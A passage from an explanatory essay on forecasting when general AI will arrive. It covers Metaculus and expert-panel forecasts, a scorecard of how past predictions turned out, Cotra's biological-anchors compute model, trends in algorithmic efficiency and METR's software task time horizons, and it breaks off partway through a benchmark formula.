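The easier Metaculus question opened in January 2020. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the criteria. A single system must hold a conversation well enough to win a minor Turing test prize, score 90% on a test of using common sense to interpret ambiguous sentences, outscore three quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT (the American university entrance test), and learn to play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Metaculus calls this "weakly general AI", though commentators have often called it AGI.

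Barnett (2020) posed the harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, in August 2020. It adds a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning, a high level of expertise in many fields, and robotic skills such as assembling a complicated object from instructions.

The medians below come from Metaculus, Hadshar, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and a discussion of Leong (2022) in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*. The careers charity 80,000 Hours gives the February 2026 figure in its review of forecasts, *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

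| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Not yet open |
| August 2020 | 2032 | – |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – |
| Spring 2022, before the April fall | 2042 | 2057 |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| Early to mid-2025 | February 2027 | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 |
| February 2026 | – | 2033 |
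| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| December 2026 | – | April 2030 |

Some of these swings are hard to justify by events. The predicted date for weakly general AI moved 15 years further away between August 2020 and October 2021, although the writer Gwern, commenting on *Metaculus predicts weak AGI in 2 years and AGI in 10*, thought 2021 had brought plenty of evidence for fast progress. Then in April 2022 it dropped to 2033 within days. Google and OpenAI had just released impressive new systems, but Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) judged them no more exciting than four or five other advances of the previous decade. The post suggested that the site's AI forecasters may have been copying each other's alarm, since many of them read the same internet forum, where a prominent researcher had just published a despairing essay. Readers of Leong's post added that the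 number of forecasters had grown by a quarter in a month, from 284 to 354, so the median could have moved without anyone changing their mind.

The median forecast for the arrival of general AI was April 2030 in early 2025, slipped to 2033, and was April 2030 again by December 2026. The date was unchanged after nearly two years of rapid progress, so the expected wait had shrunk from five years to a little over three.

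Neither definition fits the danger very well. 80,000 Hours objects that the harder question requires robotics, which lags behind and isn't needed for remote office work or research. But the question doesn't require long projects or original science, so a system could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs. On the easier question, forecasters in spring 2023 expected weakly general AI by January 2026, and the question was still open in October 2026. Read strictly, their forecast was too early. But AI was solving important open problems in mathematics by then, so the delay may be mostly because AI companies have little reason to demonstrate their models on a 1980s video game.

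In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI, with the middle half of the forecast running from 8 months to nearly 10 years. They gave a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. The extinction figure deserves less trust than the others because forecasters can't receive points for correctly predicting extinction.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

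The median forecast on an open website can change because people learned something or because different people took part, and it is hard to know which. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025, avoids this problem by surveying the same people repeatedly. It has more than 300 experts from universities, AI companies and policy organisations, 60 superforecasters, and about 1,400 members of the public.

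The institute initially misreported one of its first results. It had described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that rarely solves hard problems. In the rapid one, it outperforms any software engineer and develops new cancer treatments independently. The institute asked what percentage of panellists would then choose each state as the best match for reality. The average expert answered 23% for "rapid" and 28% for "slow". The institute published this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, although it hadn't asked how likely each state was.

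Predicting what share of a panel will call progress "rapid" is different from estimating the probability of rapid progress. Suppose Clara is certain that progress will be borderline and that half the panel will call it rapid. Dev thinks there is an even chance of progress so dramatic that everybody will call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. Both might answer 50%, though only Dev thinks dramatic progress is possible. The institute corrected its wording in early December 2025, after critics pointed this out. It had asked about a future vote because "rapid progress" has no objective test, and a vote gives the organisers a result to score forecasts against.

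The April and May 2026 wave had a better question about AGI. Panellists gave the probability that most of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then a date, assuming that happens. The question used the demanding definition based on 90th-percentile professionals. A footnote to the results words the definition differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which would be even harder to meet.

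| | Chance of agreement before 2100 | 25% date, if so | 50% date, if so | 75% date, if so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 80% | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |
| Superforecasters | 80% | – | 2047 | – |

Without the assumption, the experts' figures imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039. In 2022 superforecasters did not expect "advanced AI", a much lower bar, until 2060, so their newer date suggests that their forecasts have changed considerably. The experts' dates for the two milestones, by contrast, are close together, at 2046 and 2050.

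The panel has no earlier AGI date to compare with this one, but the institute repeated a question from 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", like electricity, and level 9 a "technology of the millennium", like agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are modest, and about three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

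### How the predictions turned out

Enough questions have now resolved to check some of these forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 tournament questions that had an answer by 2025, and its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* compares the panel's forecasts from late 2025 with what followed. The research group Epoch AI scored the forecasts for 2025 that 421 people made in AI Digest's yearly survey. Benjamin Todd and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, graded their own predictions, though Cotra graded hers ten months early (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

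| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% (superforecasters) and 8.6% (AI experts), 2022 | Gold in July 2025 |
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | 40% at the end of 2025 (AI Digest median) | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath | 32% at the end of 2026 (Todd, August 2025) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), competition programming | 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030 (panel experts, late 2025) | 33% soon after the survey closed |
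| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 (panel experts, spring 2026) | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 50% of the time | 24 hours at the end of 2026 (Cotra, January 2026) | About 12 hours in February 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion at the end of 2025 (AI Digest median) | $30.4 billion |
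| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | Apparently September 2026 |

The tournament's participants also underestimated scores on three older tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Including the Olympiad, AI experts had given the four results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Better language models tend to do better on all four tests, so the results were closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. Treating them as independent would overstate the surprise, because it would put the chance of all four happening at about 1 in 500 on the experts' figures and about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters'. Still, superforecasters had thought the Olympiad result alone very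 unlikely.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50, and they greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air. Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Individually, they did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The median forecast was much more accurate, but even it did not clearly beat assuming that the trend would continue.

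Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts underestimated the pace of AI progress. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one, but the fast trend continued. He also misjudged what steady progress looks like at low scores. A test score that has doubled from 2% to 4% may well double again from 10% to 20%, but he expected something nearer 12%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his later forecasts were better. For the 80% task length, he predicted 6 hours by the end of 2026, about double what most panellists predicted, and in October that looked on track.

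Cotra's January forecast allowed for a possible acceleration but still underestimated the pace of progress. She gave only a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she expected more than 100. Measurements at this length are imprecise, though. The February figure of 12 hours had a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours because the test contained few tasks that long.

The LiveCodeBench result also needs some caution, since it rests on only 15 problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The best earlier models had each solved only one, but together they had solved three different ones, so AI's abilities improved less than the top score did. Even so, Todd had forecast a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2026, well above the panel's average forecast, and by his account AI reached 53% a year early.

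The forecasts were most wrong about mathematics. Todd himself had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of that kind by December 2027. In 2025 the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who expected such progress. The critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

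One miss bears more directly on mass death. In 2025, OpenAI raised its rating of its models' biological, chemical and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", which the AI Digest forecasters had given only a 30% chance. Many had thought that models would be unable to invent a truly new threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they had not expected models to be much help to a person with only basic training, and that help was enough for the higher rating.

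### Forecasts that were too fast

The heads of AI companies, by contrast, have mostly predicted faster progress than occurred. In December 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, and it did not. Todd finds that company leaders were the only group that was mainly too optimistic, though not by much. What they predicted for six months ahead usually took six to 18 months. They have an interest in exciting investors, and they also see new models before anyone else.

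*AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, also predicted events somewhat too early. Progress has been 70–90% as fast as it predicted, which still makes it one of the more accurate forecasts. Yet even this scenario underestimated how much the leading company would be earning in September 2026. It predicted a rate of $38 billion a year, but Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

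The AI Digest group's forecast was too high on one of its five benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified. The group expected AI to fix 88% of the software faults in the test by the end of 2025, and the best score was 80.9%. It also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. AI has not yet had large effects on jobs or growth, but Todd and most of the panel had not predicted that it would by now.

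Half of the AI Digest group expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. They predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest, but Epoch AI found that they were no more accurate. Those with later dates did very slightly better, though the difference could be chance. So accurately predicting next year's scores is weak evidence of being right about when AI will overtake people. Lifland and Ege Erdil could agree on how fast benchmark scores will rise and still differ by many years about HLMI, because Erdil thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to whether AI can do people's actual jobs.

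### From short-range errors to long-range dates

The panel's experts expected AI to take five years to reach a programming score that it reached within weeks. Benchmark errors like this one concern how fast AI improves at tasks a computer can grade, and they don't show how far it still has to go on work with no clear right answer. If that work turns out to be much harder, a forecaster could predict progress in mathematics far too late and still be about right on AGI. The panel's long-range dates therefore may not need the same correction, such as moving 2050 to 2030.

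Panellists who think this way can mispredict a benchmark and still keep a date near mid-century without contradicting themselves. Their definition of AGI also makes a late date likely, because it requires AI to outperform professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AI did so in 95% of these occupations in 2032 but took until 2050 to do so in the last few, the AGI date would be 2050, even though the world might have become far more dangerous in the 2030s.

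Other reasons for the late dates are less reassuring. Like the sceptics in the 2023 study, many forecasters start by assuming that large changes take decades, and they can keep that assumption through many surprises. The panel also answered in spring 2026, months before AI apparently solved its first Millennium Prize problem. Metaculus forecasters, who can revise their predictions at any time, moved their date for general AI about three years earlier between February and December.

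Customers were paying the three companies almost five times as much at the end of 2025 as a year earlier. This growth is evidence against one popular argument for late dates, that models keep getting better at tests without becoming much more useful. But revenue can grow very fast while AI still does only a small part of the world's work, and so far AI has had no large effect on employment.

Overall, the record is a good reason to move these panels' dates earlier, though the errors alone don't show by how much. It is especially a reason to doubt their low probabilities for the next decade or so. The superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad gold was one such probability, and the 20% chance of AGI by 2039 implied by the experts' answers may be another.

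The record is much less useful for judging forecasts of extinction itself. In the tournament, the quarter of participants who were most accurate on short-range questions did not give clearly higher or lower estimates of the risk from AI than the least accurate quarter, and the correlation between accuracy and estimated risk was close to zero. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance.

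## Estimating a date from computing power and better algorithms

Instead of asking people for a date, some forecasters calculate when developers will have enough computing power to train a sufficiently advanced AI. Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and models trained with more operations have generally been more capable. The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate how many operations it would take to train the AI in question with the algorithms of some base year.
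2. Project how many operations developers will be able to afford for their largest training run in each later year, given what they are willing to spend and how much computation a dollar buys.
3. Project how much more efficient algorithms will become. If a new algorithm reaches the same performance with a third of the operations, each operation is worth three of the old ones.
4. Multiply the affordable operations by the gain in efficiency, and find the year in which the product reaches the requirement.

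Forecasters call the product of computing power and algorithmic efficiency "effective compute". If the requirement is R times today's effective compute, and effective compute grows g-fold every year, reaching it will take log R / log g years.

Suppose the requirement is a million times today's effective compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training computation for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. A central estimate for algorithms is a sixfold efficiency gain a year. Together, these rates increase effective compute 30-fold a year, which would meet the requirement in 4.1 years. If the largest training runs stopped growing, better algorithms alone would take 7.7 years. The table shows how the wait changes with other rates of algorithmic progress.

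| Yearly gain from algorithms | Wait if computation grows fivefold a year | Wait if computation stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 years | Never |
| 2-fold | 6.0 years | 19.9 years |
| 3-fold | 5.1 years | 12.6 years |
| 6-fold | 4.1 years | 7.7 years |
| 50-fold | 2.5 years | 3.5 years |

The million is invented, though, and choosing a real figure is the hardest part of the method.

### Cotra's biological anchors

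Ajeya Cotra made the best-known attempt while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Her *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) concerns "transformative AI", which would raise world economic growth from about 3% to about 30% a year. Nobody had trained anything like it, so she used human brains and their evolution as reference points, or anchors.

| Anchor | Main assumption | Median requirement in operations | Weight |
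|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about 1,000 times the computation a brain does by age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A roughly brain-sized network learns from tasks lasting up to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The model has as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | As above, with tasks of 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
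| Neural network, long horizon | As above, with tasks of up to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all animal brains have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | The requirement is higher still | – | 10% |

All these figures assume the algorithms of 2020. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model of that year, took about 10²³ operations to train.

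For the three neural network anchors, Cotra used this formula:

training operations = F × H × K × P^0.8

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of thought. Cotra set it at about 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, which she put at about 3 × 10¹⁴. K × P^0.8 is the number of examples the model must learn from, where K is a constant. H is the horizon, the length of experience needed for each example. The horizon is about a second for predicting the next word, but might be years for learning to master a new field. The computation needed for training rises in proportion to H, which is why the short and long horizon anchors are seven orders of magnitude apart. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty.

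The lifetime and evolution anchors don't use this formula. A brain doing 10¹⁵ operations a second does 10²⁴ in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, partly because AI needs far more experience than people do. GPT-3's training text, for example, would take a human reader about 100 lifetimes. She then lowered the probability of amounts of computation that companies could already afford, since somebody would probably have built transformative AI already if so little were enough. That raised the median to 10²⁸. For evolution, she assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time over a period of 10¹⁶ seconds.

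The anchors span 13 orders of magnitude. Cotra combined them with her projections of spending, hardware prices and algorithms to estimate a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). She also ran the model with inputs she considered conservative and aggressive. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives the resulting chance of transformative AI by 2036 as 2% with the conservative inputs, 18% with her best guesses and 45% with the aggressive ones.

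### Her 2022 revision

In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median to about 2040 and gave a 35% chance by 2036, roughly double her earlier figure.

Her most important reason was that she now thought less capable AI could be transformative. She had been picturing AI that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of developing AI, since that would soon produce AI able to do the rest. This also made long horizons seem less likely to her. She had included them because she thought a transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do, but an AI that writes code for AI research could do without that ability. She therefore gave explicit weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to around the size of a brain would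 be enough.

Cotra had other reasons too. She found that she had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how many operations a dollar bought in 2020. She also expected profitable AI products to attract more research money than her trend lines allowed for. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, and some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters predicted.

Much of the ten-year shift came from rethinking what AI would have to do, and only some from learning that progress was faster. Cotra was unsure how far to trust the change. She suspected that she was revising her estimate too slowly, to avoid making her earlier views look unreasonable, but also that she heard too little from people who expected later dates, because most of her friends expected AI soon.

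### What the 2020 model got wrong

Cotra's largest error was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares her assumptions with measurements for 2020 to 2025. She expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Her forecast of spending was close. She expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but they became three times as efficient.

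Cotra relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed for a fixed performance halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise performance on a task that no model can yet do. The retrospective argues that progress is instead slower on easy tasks like image classification, where researchers have already made the simple improvements, than at the frontier. Cotra had acknowledged spending less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

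A rough calculation shows how much this matters. From GPT-3's 10²³ operations to the medium horizon anchor at 3 × 10³⁴ is about 11.5 orders of magnitude. At 3.6-fold a year that takes 21 years, which gives 2041. At 10.7-fold it takes 11 years, which gives 2031. (This is cruder than Cotra's model, which spread its probability over all the anchors, and gives an earlier date even with her growth rate.)

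In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model that also allowed for AI speeding up its own development. Its median was 2043. Astral Codex Ten reports that when John Crox put the measured growth rates into the model in 2025, the median became 2030. That matches what many informed people now expect, which the blog describes as encouraging. But the match only shows agreement with other forecasts, and these are not fully independent of the model's result because many of those forecasters have seen the same growth rates.

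### How fast algorithms are improving

The sixfold estimate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), in which Ho and colleagues combined scores from many benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. To find how much capability extra computation adds, they compared models of different sizes within three of Meta's LLaMA families, each built with the same methods and data. They credited the rest of the improvement at the frontier to algorithms. On their scale, algorithms added 0.297 points a year, and multiplying the computation by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 points. The computation needed for a given capability was therefore falling by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

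The result depends heavily on the model family. Two families gave fourfold and fivefold gains, but LLaMA 3.1 gave a twentyfold gain, and each family had only four models. Taking all the uncertainty together, Ho and colleagues put the gain anywhere from none to 50-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold, which puts six at the top, and three would be a reasonable lower figure to use alongside it.

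Multiplying the two growth rates also assumes that they are independent. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier study found that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern improvements from small models one at a time and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that innovations they had not tested contributed less than another tenfold gain.

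Most of the missing gain seems to come from improvements that matter more at larger scale. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less computation than the older LSTM design to reach an easy target, but 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch to transformers, together with a better balance between model size and data, accounts for 88% of the gain they could explain (on a logarithmic scale). Their experiments used tiny models, so the figures for large ones are extrapolations. If those figures are right, part of what looks like steady algorithmic progress came from using more computation, and progress would slow if computation stopped growing.

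Newer evidence from inside the companies suggests that better algorithms have contributed a great deal even without bigger training runs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The industry's largest training runs had probably passed that level by 2025. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure includes the later stages of training. A commenter there also pointed out that "most" allows for Anthropic's very largest models to have used more.

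Some of this progress came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's data. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

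Pretraining, the first stage, may be improving faster too. OpenAI has published how well 13 of its models predict a fixed set of the company's own code before any later training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the prediction error has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Improvement in capability scores has not sped up nearly as much, and researchers don't yet agree on why, so it would be premature to put a sevenfold acceleration into a forecast.

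Efficiency also affects who can build dangerous AI. *backslashN's Shortform* raises the concern that international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters will fail if strong models need little computation. An extinction-level threshold defined by computation would then fall every year, towards what smaller companies and unmonitored groups can afford.

### Whether growth must slow down

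Training computation cannot grow fivefold a year for long. If it grew at that rate until 2030, the largest runs would use about 3,000 times more computation than today's. Cotra projected that the number of operations a dollar buys would double about every two and a half years, a fourfold gain over five years. Developers would have to spend nearly 800 times more on each run to cover the rest, unless they also made the runs longer. A run that costs $200 million today would cost about $156 billion, well above the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026.

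The usual reply is that revenue is also growing very fast. It grew almost fivefold across three leading companies in 2025. But from a base of $100 billion, five more years of fivefold growth would take revenue past $300 trillion, more than the output of the world economy, so both kinds of growth have to slow at some point.

Investors could force a slowdown sooner. AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, and by early December Radar Digital was reporting that OpenAI's revenue had stagnated and that the company was forecast to burn $45 billion in cash. If raising money becomes harder, companies may cancel data centres planned for 2028 and later, though most of those already under construction will probably still open. The sell-off is therefore more likely to slow growth in a few years than in 2027.

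Companies can't buy a thousandfold increase in computing power at short notice, because chip factories, power stations and grid connections take years to build. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) forecast that growth in computation would start slowing in about four years, around 2029.

Data could run short as well. Cotra's median transformative model needed about 22 trillion data points, and a commenter on her 2022 update cited an estimate that only 3.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of suitable public text existed. Later research found that data requirements rise in proportion to model size, faster than she had assumed. Developers can use audio, video and AI-generated text instead, and datasets have kept growing about 2.5-fold a year. The Sonnet models also show that capability can rise through practice on tasks, with little improvement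 in predicting text. Data therefore looks like a weaker limit than it did in 2022, at least for work such as coding, where a computer can generate tasks and check the answers.

The strongest reply to all these limits is that algorithms would continue to improve. At sixfold a year, their improvement would cover six orders of magnitude in under eight years, even if training runs did not grow. But researchers need computation to test ideas for better algorithms. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to research labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45. In this model, doubling research labour makes progress only 46% faster if computation for experiments stays the same.

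This objection stands despite Kaplan's figures, because Anthropic kept individual training runs fairly small while the industry's total supply of computing power was growing. Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company can keep its largest training run the same size and still have more chips for experiments each year. If its supply of chips for experiments also stops growing, the flat-computation column in the table above is probably too optimistic.

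A slowdown around 2030 would affect distant requirements most. If the requirement is six orders of magnitude away, developers would reach it about when growth slows. If it is twelve orders away, four years of 30-fold annual growth followed by sixfold annual growth from algorithms alone would take almost 12 years, compared with eight at the full rate. With threefold algorithmic progress, it would take 19 years. The chance of reaching the milestone in any given year is therefore higher in the next few years than after 2030. If a forecaster's early dates pass without the milestone being reached, the forecaster should move the median later by more than the number of years that have passed.

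### Whether anyone knows the requirement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected the method altogether. He saw no reason to think that the amount of computation used by brains or evolution indicates how much an AI needs. He also expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant, just as people in 1900 could not have predicted when they could build an aeroplane by extrapolating from earlier machines. The economist David Roodman, in a review discussed in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, mainly objected to how Cotra combined rival anchors. Her overall curve is an average of seven guesses, weighted by her own intuitions.

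Holden Karnofsky has defended the method, but he agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of its details. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argues that it is useful for setting limits on plausible dates. For instance, if evolution's 10⁴¹ operations would probably be enough, then the requirement is probably no higher than that, although developers may never be able to afford that much computing power.

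Faster growth in effective compute also makes the forecast date less sensitive to errors in the estimated compute requirement. An error of three orders of magnitude shifts the date by more than five years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, but by only two if it grows 30-fold. Covering the 13 orders of magnitude between the lifetime and evolution anchors takes 23 years at the slower rate and nine at the faster one. This helps explain why Cotra's error about algorithms affected her forecast more than any mistake in her anchors. Astral Codex Ten found that removing every anchor except the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, hardly changes her result.

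The nine-year figure depends on computation growing fivefold a year across all 13 orders of magnitude, which limits on money, chips and power make very unlikely. If computation stopped growing and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, covering the same range would take 27 years. The method therefore works best for requirements that developers will reach before growth slows.

Under Cotra's framework, some of the anchors may be close. If algorithms have improved three- to sixfold a year since 2020, a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 2026 is equivalent to one of between 7 × 10²⁸ and 5 × 10³⁰ operations with 2020 algorithms. That exceeds the median for the lifetime anchor, yet AI has not transformed the economy, which is some evidence against that anchor. The short horizon anchor, at 10³¹, would be less than two years away at current growth rates. Cotra gave it a weight of 20% in 2020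 and moved weight towards short horizons in her 2022 revision.

This is a reason to take early dates seriously, but it does not show that 10³¹ is enough. Nobody has measured how much computation transformative AI requires, and it may need an idea that no amount of computation can replace. None of the anchors is an estimate of the computation needed to train an AI that could kill everyone. Training an AI to design a pathogen might take much less computation than training one to transform the economy, while training one to defeat every human defence might take more.

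The growth rates are real measurements and limit how much the ignorance matters, so the method does more than turn ignorance into a date. The 2020 model's more serious fault was overconfidence. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, criticised it for treating rates such as algorithmic progress as single fixed values. As a result, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median. A version that let algorithmic progress range from 1.3-fold to sixfold a year would have given early dates a much higher probability.

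Some forecasters have since based their estimates on evidence from existing models instead of the brain. As *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains, the AI Futures Project estimates the effective compute needed to automate coding from the growth in the length of software tasks that AI can complete. The forecaster still has to guess how long those tasks must be before AI can replace a company's programmers.

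## Extending measured trends in what AI can do

The AI Futures Project takes its task lengths from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. METR does not count the model's own working time, which may be only minutes.

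### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 computer-marked tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the easiest is to pick out the shell script from four files, which takes a person three seconds. A middling one is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, which takes a programmer about an hour. One of the harder ones is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster, which takes eight hours.

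The measurement has four steps:

1. Experienced professionals attempt the tasks while someone times them. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 21 tasks they had no timings and used their own estimates.
2. Each AI model attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure.
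3. For each model, the researchers fit a curve that relates its success rate to task length.
4. They read the time horizon off the curve and plot it against the model's release date.

The curve in the third step is a logistic function:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which p is one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is h × e^(−1.39/β). OpenAI's o3, for example, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. If its β were 0.86, its 80% horizon would be 22 minutes, and it would succeed on about 12% of tasks that take people 18 hours.

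Between GPT-2 in 2019 and o3 in 2025, the 50% horizon rose from two seconds to 110 minutes. It doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240). The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate. Kwa and colleagues trust this rate more than any single model's horizon. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in how hard they are for AI, so an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon together but leave the doubling rate much the same.

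### From seven months to less than four

By January 2026 the best models could do most of the tasks, and METR revised the suite. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more, up from 14. The doubling time depends on both the suite and the starting year:

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
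| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days (using the old figures for the earliest models) |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The rows differ mostly because progress was faster in later years, and the columns differ largely because the tasks changed. On the revised suite, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR considers the new suite better but acknowledges that it probably measures a slightly different mix of difficulty.

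METR published another update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take people about a working week. Horizons that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold for a seven-month doubling time.

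Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. That would reach 40 hours, a working week, in August 2026 if it doubled every 3.6 months, or in February 2027 if it doubled every seven months. Assuming the November figure is also for 50% success, growth in 2026 followed the faster rate.

### Whether other measures sped up too

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, so it does not depend on a single set of tasks. When Todd described it in spring 2026 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, it covered 37 benchmarks. Anthropic has its own version, which probably uses a larger set of internal benchmarks.

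The index uses item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimate the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. Epoch AI has built a similar index for mathematics, in which the chance that model i answers question j correctly is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)))

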